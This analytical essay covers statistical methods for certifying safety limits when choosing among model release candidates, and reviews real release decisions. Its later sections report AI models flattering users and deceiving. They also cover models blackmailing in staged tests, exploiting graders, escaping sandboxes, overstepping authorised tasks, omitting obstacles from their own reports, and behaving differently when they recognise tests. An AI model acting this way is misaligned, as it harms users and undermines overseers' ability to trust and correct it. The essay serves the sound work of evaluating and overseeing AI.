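Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, state this as a theorem. If R(λ) is the true failure rate of a setting λ, α is the limit and δ is the permitted risk of error, then

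P( R(λ) ≤ α for every λ that passes ) ≥ 1 − δ.

They had in mind the settings of a finished model, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object, but the theorem applies equally to a list of release candidates. They note that the user may pick whichever passing setting does best on another measure, even one computed from the same data.

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage for a candidate named in advance, but not for a winner chosen using the same data. If twelve candidates are equally safe and their scores are independent, an ordinary 95% upper limit on the winner's violation rate has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of falling below the true rate.

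Choosing the least cautious option that looks acceptable can also break a limit. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer a question only when their uncertainty is below a threshold. An earlier method took the highest threshold at which the errors in a sample seemed low enough. Wang, Ye and colleagues constructed an exact example in which that method exceeds the target error rate. To find a safe starting threshold, they bound the errors at every threshold on a list simultaneously and then choose from those that pass.

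### Dividing the error allowance

The simplest valid test is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% equally among the K candidates. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so twelve tests at 0.05/12 carry a total risk of at most 5%. This holds however strongly the candidates' scores are correlated, so the developer can test them all on the same prompts.

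The developer finds the pass mark as it would for a single candidate, but uses 0.05/K in place of 0.05, where K is the number of candidates. With twelve candidates, this is 0.42% for each. If the limit is 4% and the suite has 400 items, a candidate with a true violation rate of exactly 4% has a 0.35% chance of six or fewer violations and a 0.89% chance of seven or fewer. The pass mark is therefore six violations, compared with nine for a single candidate.

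With a 1% limit on the violation rate and no violations observed, the required sample rises from 299 items to 546. The requirement grows slowly as candidates are added, and even 1,200 candidates would need only 1,004 items.

The same correction gives a valid upper limit to report for the chosen candidate's violation rate. If that candidate has five violations in 400, the ordinary 95% upper limit is 2.6%, while the limit that holds for all twelve candidates at once is 3.6%.

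In the earlier example, six candidates had a true rate of 3% and six more capable ones had 5%. When the developer released the most capable candidate with a measured rate of 4% or less, it chose an unacceptable one 76.5% of the time. With the corrected pass mark of 6, the chance of choosing an unacceptable candidate falls to about 0.1%. But each acceptable candidate now passes only 4.4% of the time, so if the scores are independent, the developer keeps the incumbent in about three cases out of four. This is because 400 items are too few to reliably distinguish 3% from 4%, and the developer keeps the incumbent when the evidence is unclear.

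*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and passes every candidate that Bonferroni passes, and sometimes more. It uses each candidate's p-value, which here is the chance that a candidate exactly at the limit would have so few violations. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with 0.05/(K − j + 1), passing candidates until a p-value is too large. The threshold rises with each pass because the 0.05 allowance is divided among fewer remaining candidates. The gain over Bonferroni is small unless many candidates are clearly safe. In the invented case, a candidate with seven violations passes only if at least seven others have six or fewer.

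### Testing in an order fixed in advance

The developer can avoid dividing the 5% if it decides the order of testing before it sees any scores on these items. It then tests each candidate at the full 5%, with a pass mark of 9, and stops at the first failure.

This *fixed-sequence testing* keeps the chance of passing any unacceptable candidate at or below 5%, however many candidates there are. The first unacceptable candidate in the order has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the developer tests the candidates after it only if it passes.

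Here is an invented set of results. The developer used old development prompts to rank its candidates from safest to least safe, then ran the candidates on the 400 items. The six candidates not shown each had 15 or more violations.

| Candidate, in order of expected safety | Violations in 400 | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 58 |
| 2 | 6 | 62 |
| 3 | 8 | 66 |
| 4 | 10 | 63 |
| 5 | 9 | 70 |
| 6 | 13 | 73 |

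The procedures reach different decisions from the same results:

| Procedure | Candidates that pass | Released | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 1, 2 | 2 | 62 |
| Holm's method | 1, 2 | 2 | 62 |
| Fixed order, safest first | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 66 |
| Fixed order, without candidate 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Fixed order, most capable first | None | Incumbent | – |

Testing the safest candidate first gains power because candidate 3 can pass with as many as nine violations. But candidate 4 then fails, which prevents the developer from testing candidate 5. The development prompts and capability tests had already shown candidate 4 to be both less safe and less capable than candidate 3, so it was never worth testing. Removing it beforehand lets the developer release candidate 5.

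*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a general method. Pareto Testing uses one part of the data to find the Pareto frontier and order the candidates on it, starting with those most likely to meet the limits. It then runs a fixed-sequence test on the other part and selects the best candidate that passes. Each less safe candidate on the frontier is better in some other way, so the test skips candidates that offer no benefit for their added risk.

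The experiments applied Pareto Testing to BERT, an older language model that can be sped up by skipping some of its computation. The goal was to find, among 6,480 possible settings, the one that used the least computation while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit, with 90% confidence. A Bonferroni correction would have allowed each setting an error probability of about 0.000015. On five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found settings that used less computation than those found by the other valid methods, at every limit tested. On the task where breaches were compared, choosing the best-looking setting without a correction exceeded the limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time. The experiments concern computation rather than safety, but the statistical problem is the same.

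A bad order can make fixed-sequence testing useless. If candidate 1 had had ten violations by bad luck, the test would have stopped immediately and passed no candidates, while the Bonferroni correction would still have passed candidate 2. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), which applies Pareto Testing to locating sounds with microphones, warns that a good order is hard to find when there are many settings with no obvious structure.

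As a compromise, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the order and dividing the allowance among them. The invented candidates come from two training runs, so the developer could order each run separately and give each 2.5%, which makes the pass mark 8. One bad result would then stop testing in only one run. A more general version, *sequential graphical testing*, also lets the developer reuse an allowance. If every candidate from one run passed, its 2.5% would move to the other run.

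The guarantee holds for any order chosen without using the final test items, so the data that set the order don't have to be good evidence. The developer can set it using prompts that its engineers have already read repeatedly, which would be worthless for confirmation, and keep all 400 unspoiled items for the test.

A candidate often has to meet more than one limit, for example on violations and on over-refusal. *Learn then Test* gives each candidate the largest of its p-values across these limits, so a candidate passes only if it meets every limit. The developer doesn't have to divide the allowance again among the limits.

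### Certifying a floor under the worst answers

A violation rate treats every answer as either acceptable or not. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) instead uses graded scores and aims to choose a model whose bad answers are not too bad. Several judge models score each answer from 0 to 100, where higher is better. For each candidate, the method looks for a *floor*, a score that at least 90% of the candidate's answers reach.

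Their simpler method, exact COPS, needs only one set of items. It sorts each candidate's n scores and uses the r-th lowest as the floor, where r is the largest number that satisfies

K · P( Binomial(n, 0.10) < r ) ≤ 0.05.

With 20 candidates and 1,000 items, r is 74, so the floor is the 74th lowest score instead of the 100th. This difference allows for luck across all 20 candidates. With 50 items, no r satisfies the condition, so the method can't certify anything.

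StepCOPS needs two data sets. It uses the first to propose a floor for each candidate, which is the 7.5th percentile of that candidate's scores. It then counts how many of the candidate's answers in the second set fall below that floor, calculates a binomial p-value, and applies Holm's method across the candidates. It selects the candidate with the highest certified floor, or none if no floor is high enough.

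Shihab and colleagues compared ways of choosing among 24 configurations, which combined six small open models, two system prompts and two randomness settings. They drew prompts from eleven benchmarks, used 4,000 to propose floors and 2,500 to certify them, and repeated the process 500 times.

| Way of choosing | Average score | Score that 90% of answers reach | Certified floor | No choice made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
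| Highest average | 82.4 | 49.6 | – | 0% |
| Highest average within tested limits | 80.0 | 62.4 | Set in advance | 4.8% |
| Exact COPS | 78.0 | 63.6 | 60.9 | 0% |
| Proposed floors, Bonferroni | 78.1 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 5.6% |
| StepCOPS | 78.6 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 2.4% |

The candidate with the highest average ranked 18th of 24 by its worst answers. StepCOPS lowered the average score by 3.8 points but raised the score that 90% of answers reach by 15.5. Most of that gain comes from taking bad answers into account at all, since every method that did so was within a few points of StepCOPS.

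The smaller differences are less trustworthy. With 2,500 items and 24 candidates, the formula for exact COPS gives the 208th lowest score, which is above the 8th percentile. That should usually be a higher floor than the 7.5th percentile that StepCOPS proposes, so it is surprising that exact COPS scored 1.5 points lower. The figures for StepCOPS also match those of a single candidate, although the method chose that candidate in only 84% of trials. StepCOPS's claimed advantage over exact COPS needs an independent check.

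A developer usually wants the best performance above a safety floor, rather than the highest possible floor. Under a rule from Shihab and colleagues, the developer sets the required floor in advance and releases the candidate with the best average performance among those whose certified floors are at least that high. If no candidate qualifies, the developer keeps the baseline. No further correction is needed, because the certified floors already hold for all the candidates at once. In their tests on simulated robots, choosing the candidate with the highest floor lowered average performance by about 9%, and this rule recovered most of the loss.

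A floor that 90% of answers reach doesn't show how harmful the other 10% are. A candidate with a 4% violation rate could have all its violations below that floor. The hypothetical developer would need to lower the share of answers allowed below the floor from 10% to 4% and set the floor at the score that separates acceptable answers from violations. The method would then be the binomial test again.

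A valid floor also doesn't ensure a good choice. In a pilot with six configurations and only 150 prompts for certification, exact COPS chose a model whose 10th-percentile score on other prompts was 0.30 (higher is better). The model with the best average had a 10th-percentile score of 0.65. The certified floor was correct, but with so few prompts it was a poor guide to which model was safer.

### Correcting the winner's score

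The procedures so far decide which candidates pass, but a developer may also want to know how good the winner really is. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019; published in an economics journal in 2024) provides estimates and confidence intervals that account for how the winner was chosen.

Suppose two candidates have independent, normally distributed scores with a standard error of 1 point, and the first wins with a measured violation rate of 3%. Had its score been higher than the runner-up's, it would not have won. Its score therefore comes from a normal curve cut off at the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true rate μ that would put the observed score exactly in the middle of that cut-off curve, so that half of all winning scores would be lower:

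Φ(s₁ − μ) = ½ · Φ(s₂ − μ).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the winner and the runner-up, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The result depends heavily on how close the two scores are.

| Winner's measured rate | Runner-up's measured rate | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 3.0% | 3.1% | 9.8% |

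The method barely changes the estimate for a clear winner. After a near-tie, however, it can estimate a true rate near 10% for a candidate with a measured rate of 3% and a standard error of 1 point, which is implausible. Across repeated evaluations in which the same candidate wins, the estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, but it can still be far off when the contest is close.

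Andrews and colleagues therefore also developed a hybrid method for users who need intervals that are right on average over the candidates that might have won. It combines the conditional calculation with a simultaneous bound over all the candidates, which prevents near-ties from producing extremely wide intervals. *Valuing Winners* found the hybrid more stable than resampling methods in simulations, but the hybrid's intervals were wider than necessary.

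No correction in that comparison was best for every purpose. The uncorrected score gave the least biased estimate when the options differed greatly. Cross-fitting, which uses some of the data to choose and the rest to estimate, did best when they were nearly equal. Corrections also tend to make estimates noisier, so a developer checking whether the winner beats its current model may find the corrected estimate less biased but too uncertain to tell.

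*Valuing Winners* recommends choosing the candidate using uncorrected scores from all the data. A correction is useful afterwards, when the developer reports what users can expect, and it has to match the rule the developer used to choose. The formula above assumes that the developer chose the candidate with the lowest violation rate, so it would be wrong if the developer instead released the most capable candidate within a violation limit. A simultaneous bound would still be valid in that case.

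### When the guarantee fails

All of these guarantees require the developer to fix its candidates before seeing their results on the test items. If engineers use the scores to build a thirteenth candidate, that is adaptive reuse, and dividing the 5% by thirteen is not enough to keep the guarantee valid.

The developer must also count every candidate it scored. Suppose it tried 40 on these items and dropped 28 before drawing up the list of 12. The allowance is then 0.05/40 and the pass mark is 5. A team that corrects for only 12 candidates because it doesn't know about the other 28 will overstate its evidence.

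The items must be independent draws from the cases that matter, though the candidates' results can be correlated with each other. In their robot simulations, Shihab and colleagues found that floors meant to hold at least 95% of the time did so in 95.7% of trials when the items were separate runs. When the items were successive pieces of the same runs, the figure fell to 91.8%, and to 83.9% with stronger dependence. Using several wordings of one harmful request as separate items would cause the same problem. If the items are independent but come from the wrong population, the guarantee holds for that population and may mean little for real users.

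The scoring must also be correct. If the judge model misses a quarter of all violations, a candidate with a true rate of 5.3% appears to have a rate of 4%, so the test treats it as exactly at the limit. StepCOPS certifies its judges' score, which isn't the same as safety. Its combined score takes the median of three judges and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. This reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. When the researchers reworded the refusals in answers without changing their meaning, one judge's score moved by more than 20 points in 19.6% of cases, and the combined score moved that much in 8.9%.

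### The cost compared with a confirmation set

Suppose the developer has 400 items in total for its twelve candidates. It can test all twelve on every item with a Bonferroni correction, use 200 items to choose and the other 200 to confirm the choice, or test the candidates in a fixed order. The table gives the chance that one particular acceptable candidate passes.

| True violation rate | All 400 items, Bonferroni (at most 6) | 200 confirmation items (at most 3) | All 400 items, first in a fixed order (at most 9) |
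|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 86% | 99% |
| 2% | 31% | 43% | 72% |
| 3% | 4% | 15% | 24% |

A candidate with a true rate of 2% is more likely to pass if the developer holds back half the items than if they use the Bonferroni correction. But the held-back items test only the candidate the developer chose, while the correction tests all twelve. If four of the twelve had true rates of 2%, the chance that at least one passed under the correction would be 77% if their scores were independent. Shared prompts would lower that figure, but not below 31%, the chance for a single candidate.

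The fixed order does best when the developer has a good idea which candidates are safe. The last column applies only to the first candidate, because a later candidate can pass only if every earlier one does. A developer with plenty of old development prompts should probably use them to order the Pareto frontier and keep all 400 items for the test. A developer with no basis for an order should choose between the Bonferroni correction and a confirmation set based on how many good candidates it expects.

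Running the tests also costs money. The Bonferroni correction requires 4,800 answers, twelve for each of 400 items, and dividing the set requires 2,600. Fixed-sequence testing can stop early. In the example above, it would have taken 2,000 answers without candidate 4. For agent tasks that run for hours, that saving could matter more than a few points of statistical power.

Unlike these methods, a confirmation set gives an unbiased score for the candidate that users will receive. After simultaneous testing, the developer can state an upper bound on the violation rate, but the measured rate is still biased low, and the capability score that decided the release is still biased high.

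### Pass, fail or more evidence needed

A candidate that misses the pass mark isn't necessarily unsafe. One with a true violation rate of 2% has more than six violations in 400 about two-thirds of the time. Busany therefore proposes a release rule with three outcomes. The candidate passes if the evidence shows it is better than the incumbent and meets the safety limits. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer defers the decision and keeps the incumbent. Otherwise, the candidate fails.

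His example compares three candidates for a customer-support assistant on 500 test questions. To replace the incumbent, a candidate must improve accuracy by at least one percentage point and give biased answers less than 5% of the time.

| Candidate | Gain in accuracy (interval) | Safety evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 points (1.2 to 2.8) | Bias between 3.8% and 6.2% | Fail |
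| Second | 0.5 points (−0.3 to 1.3) | Acceptable | Defer |
| Third | 1.8 points (1.1 to 2.5) | Within the limits | Pass |

The first decision is questionable. An interval from 3.8% to 6.2% includes rates on both sides of the limit, so the evidence on bias is inconclusive and Busany's own definition seems to call for a deferral. Users keep the incumbent either way, but a developer may abandon a failed candidate and collect more evidence on a deferred one. Busany doesn't say how the rule should allow for testing several candidates, and lists that as an open problem.

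With twelve candidates and 400 items, a binomial test can show that a candidate is below the 4% limit if it has six or fewer violations. It can show that a candidate is above the limit if it has 28 or more, with a separate 5% risk of wrongly failing any good candidate. Results from 7 to 27 are inconclusive, and a candidate with a true rate of 5% would nearly always fall in that range.

Deferring therefore makes sense only if the developer can get more items and plans for them in advance. Suppose it decides at the start to run 400 items and then, for the undecided candidates, another 400. It allots half of the 5% to each stage. A candidate then passes with at most 5 violations in the first 400 items, or at most 16 in all 800. A candidate with a true rate of 2% passes more than half the time, compared with 31% in a single test of 400. If the developer keeps adding items until its favourite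 passes, each addition gives that candidate another chance to pass by luck, and the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

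## How real release decisions were made

Developers rarely describe a release decision in enough detail for an outsider to recalculate it. Their accounts do show what evidence they had, and sometimes which part of it was decisive. One of the fullest accounts describes a release that went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A week later, the company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

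OpenAI builds such an update from many small changes to training. It often tests each change separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal (a score that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

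OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. It generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts before users see it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like it. Internal experts also spent time talking to the model. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests in the deployment process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems and had discussed the risk for some time.

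OpenAI therefore had to choose whether to trust the favorable measurements or the vague unease of a few testers. It launched the update because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

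In its account, OpenAI explains its reasoning openly but gives no scores. It also doesn't say how many people took part in the A/B test, who made the final decision, or how many combinations of changes it tried, so outsiders can't tell whether the launched version was the first one OpenAI assembled or the best of many.

Even so, the main problem was that OpenAI had no score for sycophancy, and this doesn't show that it overfitted its tests. Overfitting would have produced a misleadingly good sycophancy score. The offline evaluations measured other things, so they would probably have looked just as good on fresh prompts. A larger A/B test would have estimated users' approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown how much of that approval came from flattery.

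The A/B test had a weakness that resembles training on a test. OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also used such ratings as a measure in its A/B tests. The users in the trial were new, so the model had not trained on their ratings, but a model trained to win approval will tend to win it from new users too. The trial was therefore poor evidence on the point that troubled the testers, yet OpenAI based its launch decision on it. How much the ratings contributed to the problem is uncertain, since OpenAI lists them as one likely cause among several.

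OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
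- It would get better at testing whether models follow its Model Spec, the document that describes how they should behave.
- It would announce even subtle updates, and list known limitations.

Letting impressions block a launch only partly conflicts with the advice to fix the decision rule before seeing any scores, because a veto can stop a release but can't excuse a failed test. A good candidate may still be held back for reasons nobody can check. A developer can reduce that risk by treating unease as a reason to defer the decision and write a test. Suppose an update flattered users on 20% of suitable prompts and the incumbent on 10%, and the two behaved differently on a fifth of the prompts. A paired comparison on 200 prompts would detect the change nearly nine times in ten. Writing 200 prompts takes much less effort than withdrawing a model from ChatGPT.

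### Passing after many snapshots

Anthropic ran many of the same tests on successive snapshots of Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, and used the results to guide training. It was still testing several snapshots when it released Claude Opus 5 in 2026.

The Opus 4 system card did not state when testing would stop. One critic inferred that Anthropic would continue until a snapshot passed enough of the tests and then release it. The critic argued that this process could not be relied on to catch a misaligned model, because any model released this way would have passed, whether or not it was aligned. Two kinds of bad model would get through, according to the critic: one that recognises tests and behaves well until its release, and one that has learned to behave well in the tested situations but not in similar ones. A snapshot might also pass by luck, despite having the same tendencies as snapshots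 that failed.

This resembles MacDermott's warning about training on a test, except that here people read the results and adjust the training. The critic suspected that if a company released a deceptive model, honestly believing it had checked enough, its system card would look much like Anthropic's. The critic suggested consulting some tests rarely, ideally only once, after all other work was finished. But the critic also recognized that if the last test goes badly, the developer will try to fix the model, and the test then becomes one more guide to development.

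A contributor to the alignment assessment replied that this did not describe Anthropic's process well. Most of the assessment used *adaptive* methods, in which people and programs search for situations that make the model misbehave, instead of a fixed set of prompts. The team also left some problems largely alone, such as Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in certain staged situations. It made some general attempts to improve the model's character but did nothing specific about the blackmail, because it didn't understand the cause and training on similar scenarios would have been too narrow a patch. The contributor accepted the critic's description for more routine behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

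The reply is persuasive about chance error, because a snapshot tested on newly invented situations can't benefit from luck on old ones. But as the contributor conceded, adaptive methods mostly move the problem from the test situations to the search for them. If a developer keeps revising a model until its best searchers find nothing, the remaining faults will be the ones those searchers miss.

The contributor also corrected an earlier claim that the team had done nothing about the model's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, saying later that there had been some mitigation, probably with little effect. If someone who worked on the assessment can misremember which findings influenced training, outsiders can hardly reconstruct that history without a log.

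A second contributor said the team stopped once it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to justify delaying the launch. The team discounted tests that had strongly influenced training and looked harder at others, but it didn't deliberately leave any test's results unread until the end. This approach is more careful than the rule the critic inferred, but the team still judges whether safety is worth a delay after seeing the results, and without a numerical limit.

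The second contributor's best argument was that testing many snapshots can produce evidence that a single final test can't. A deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage, perhaps early in training when it was worse at hiding. If it had a 10% chance of giving itself away at each snapshot, independently of the others, ten snapshots would expose it 65% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because successive snapshots share most of their training and would tend to hide the same things.

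The argument also depends on how the developer responds when a model misbehaves. Suppose one model behaves well at all ten snapshots, and another misbehaves at the third and fourth until training removes the visible signs. Their final scores could be identical, so a reader who sees only those scores couldn't tell that the second model is much more worrying.

Both contributors said the alignment assessment was not meant to prove Opus 4 safe. According to one of them, the argument for releasing it rested mainly on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, together with safeguards against misuse. That is a reasonable defence of the 2025 decision, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after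 models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### The Opus 4.8 card and the models that followed

A later critique examined the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Its author found the card unusually thorough but claimed that Anthropic had drawn some conclusions more confidently than its methods allowed. The author did not claim that the model was unsafe.

One critic objected to Anthropic's choice of judges. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised the training records of its successor, Opus 4.8, and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. A variant of Opus 4.7 was also one of two models that investigated Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit the judge's biases, and tested whether the judge rated work more favourably when told it was Claude's. The critic replied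 that this test detects only favouritism towards work labelled as Claude's. Two models with similar training can make the same mistakes even when the judge doesn't know whose work it is rating. The critic is right, and the evidence on panels of judge models suggests that such shared errors are common.

Another objection was that Opus 4.8 may behave better when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could distinguish evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic also suppressed the patterns inside the model that represent being evaluated, and the model became moderately more willing to help with misuse and to deceive without being told to. However, suppressing one of several meaningless patterns reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly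 as much as suppressing the real ones did. Part of the change may therefore have come from disturbing the model at all. The experiment gives reason to doubt the test scores, but it can't show how large the error is.

The card also reported that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote in its reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways the task didn't intend. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs of attempts to exploit a grader in about 0.5% of sampled episodes. The critic inferred that monitoring the written reasoning misses some of this behaviour. Anthropic agreed that such monitoring may not be enough by itself, but regarded some of the cases behind the 0.5% as harmless. That figure was also an average over the later stages of training, so the released snapshot's rate could be higher or lower. A developer that measures several snapshots needs to say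 which one each number applies to. Another Claude model reviewed a near-final draft of the card and asked Anthropic to confirm that a claim about late training applied to the version it would ship.

The critic also objected that Anthropic had rewritten a decision rule, its threshold for the most serious chemical and biological risks. The old wording concerned a model that could help people create and use such weapons, while the new wording requires a model to do the work of scarce experts. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the critic considered it a higher bar and pointed out that a model below the new threshold might still be above the old one. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold between models, but it should then publish the result under both versions.

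The card includes results from outside testers as well as Anthropic's own audits. One of these testers was AISI. Another was Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, which had Opus 4.8 run a simulated retail business and did not see the bad conduct that earlier Claude models had shown. Anthropic attributed the improvement to removing training that had focused on business skills and on resisting hostile agents. Opus 4.8 also did worse at business, so this is one of the few published cases in which a developer identified a specific capability that a model lost along with some bad behaviour.

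Anthropic reported a much larger improvement for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 3.3%.

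With 1,800 independent scenarios, the standard error at 3.1% is about 0.4 points. The fall from 21% is far too large to be chance, but the difference from Opus 5.5 could easily be. The fall is harder to interpret because the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, also mentioned suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and says that it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside testing and study of the model's internals. The drop probably reflects some real improvement, but these scenarios can't show how much of it will persist when a model doesn't treat the situation as a test.

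### A more capable model held back

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the preceding model. In some of them, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

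Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had nonetheless become more capable at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". These strengths may be connected to its faults, because an agent that learns to push through obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. In some cases, GPT-6.1 Astra turned to outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome problems.

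Explaining the decision, Jain said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," but also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work. The word "trade-off" suggests a weighted sum, but OpenAI's decision to keep its existing model in use, as the invented developer would keep its incumbent, is more consistent with a bar, meaning a safety limit. The press didn't report where the bar was or when the company set it.

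There is some evidence that OpenAI's criteria predated the decision. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published less than four weeks earlier, already had sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The decision also fits the promises OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. Before those promises, it had used deception tests more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

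Since training and selection tend to inflate a model's scores, a failure of this kind is stronger evidence than a pass, though it could still come from a flawed test or an unlucky sample. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends gives scores, the number of versions tested or the size of the decline, so outsiders can't tell whether the failure was narrow or clear.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to find the cause of the deceptive behaviour, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This training may have fixed the fault, but if OpenAI rewarded good behaviour on the tests that had revealed it, or on close copies of them, passing those tests later would be weak evidence of a fix.

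OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work, released nearly two months after the company gave up on its predecessor. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

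That is worryingly similar to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model's fault may be much milder, or OpenAI may have judged the same kind of fault differently the second time. To find out, a reader would need the pass mark and the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same reporting tests. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra does show that OpenAI doesn't require a new model to match the old one on every alignment test.

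OpenAI also found that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, so earlier refusal results no longer fully applied. Mowshowitz describes the jailbreak problem as only partly mitigated. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz argues that if tests are becoming more misleading while the dangers grow, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He can't show this from the scores, but the evidence on evaluation awareness makes it a reasonable concern.

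### What an outside reader would need

Someone judging a developer's choice first needs to know how many candidates the developer scored. Suppose the invented developer announces that its model had 7 violations in 400 prompts. If it tested only that model, this is good evidence that the true rate is below the 4% limit, because a model exactly at the limit would have 7 or fewer violations only 0.9% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, the evidence is still sufficient if the developer chose among five candidates, but not if it chose among six. The announcement would be the same in both cases, just as a leaderboard score looks the same whether a company privately tested one version or 27. The number of candidates should include snapshots and versions with different system prompts or filters.

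Readers also need the scores of the candidates a developer rejected, but developers usually compare a new model with older ones instead. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, and calls this a Pareto improvement. That comparison helps someone decide whether to upgrade. But without scores for the other versions of Astra that OpenAI considered, readers can't tell whether it passed over one that was safer and slightly less capable.

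A list of tests should include the purpose of each one. The most useful example is the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card. Six days after publication, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment evaluations it had built after training, and of how a honeypot test (a planted opportunity to cheat) related to the training and to an earlier incident in which its agents attacked another company. It also warned that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A test built after training can't have guided that training, but it could still have influenced the choice among snapshots, so a reader would want to know when the developer first ran it and on which versions.

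Results both with and without safeguards matter because a candidate includes the model and the filters around it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues made this argument in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They tested four models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry and on realistic harmful requests based on those questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge, answering 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the harmful requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also complied with fewer than 15%, but they knew less, so a failure of their safeguards would have mattered less.

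Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without their safety measures, so they used harmless-looking questions instead. They chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily, to illustrate the method. The comparison is too rough to rank those models, but it shows why a low compliance rate is incomplete evidence.

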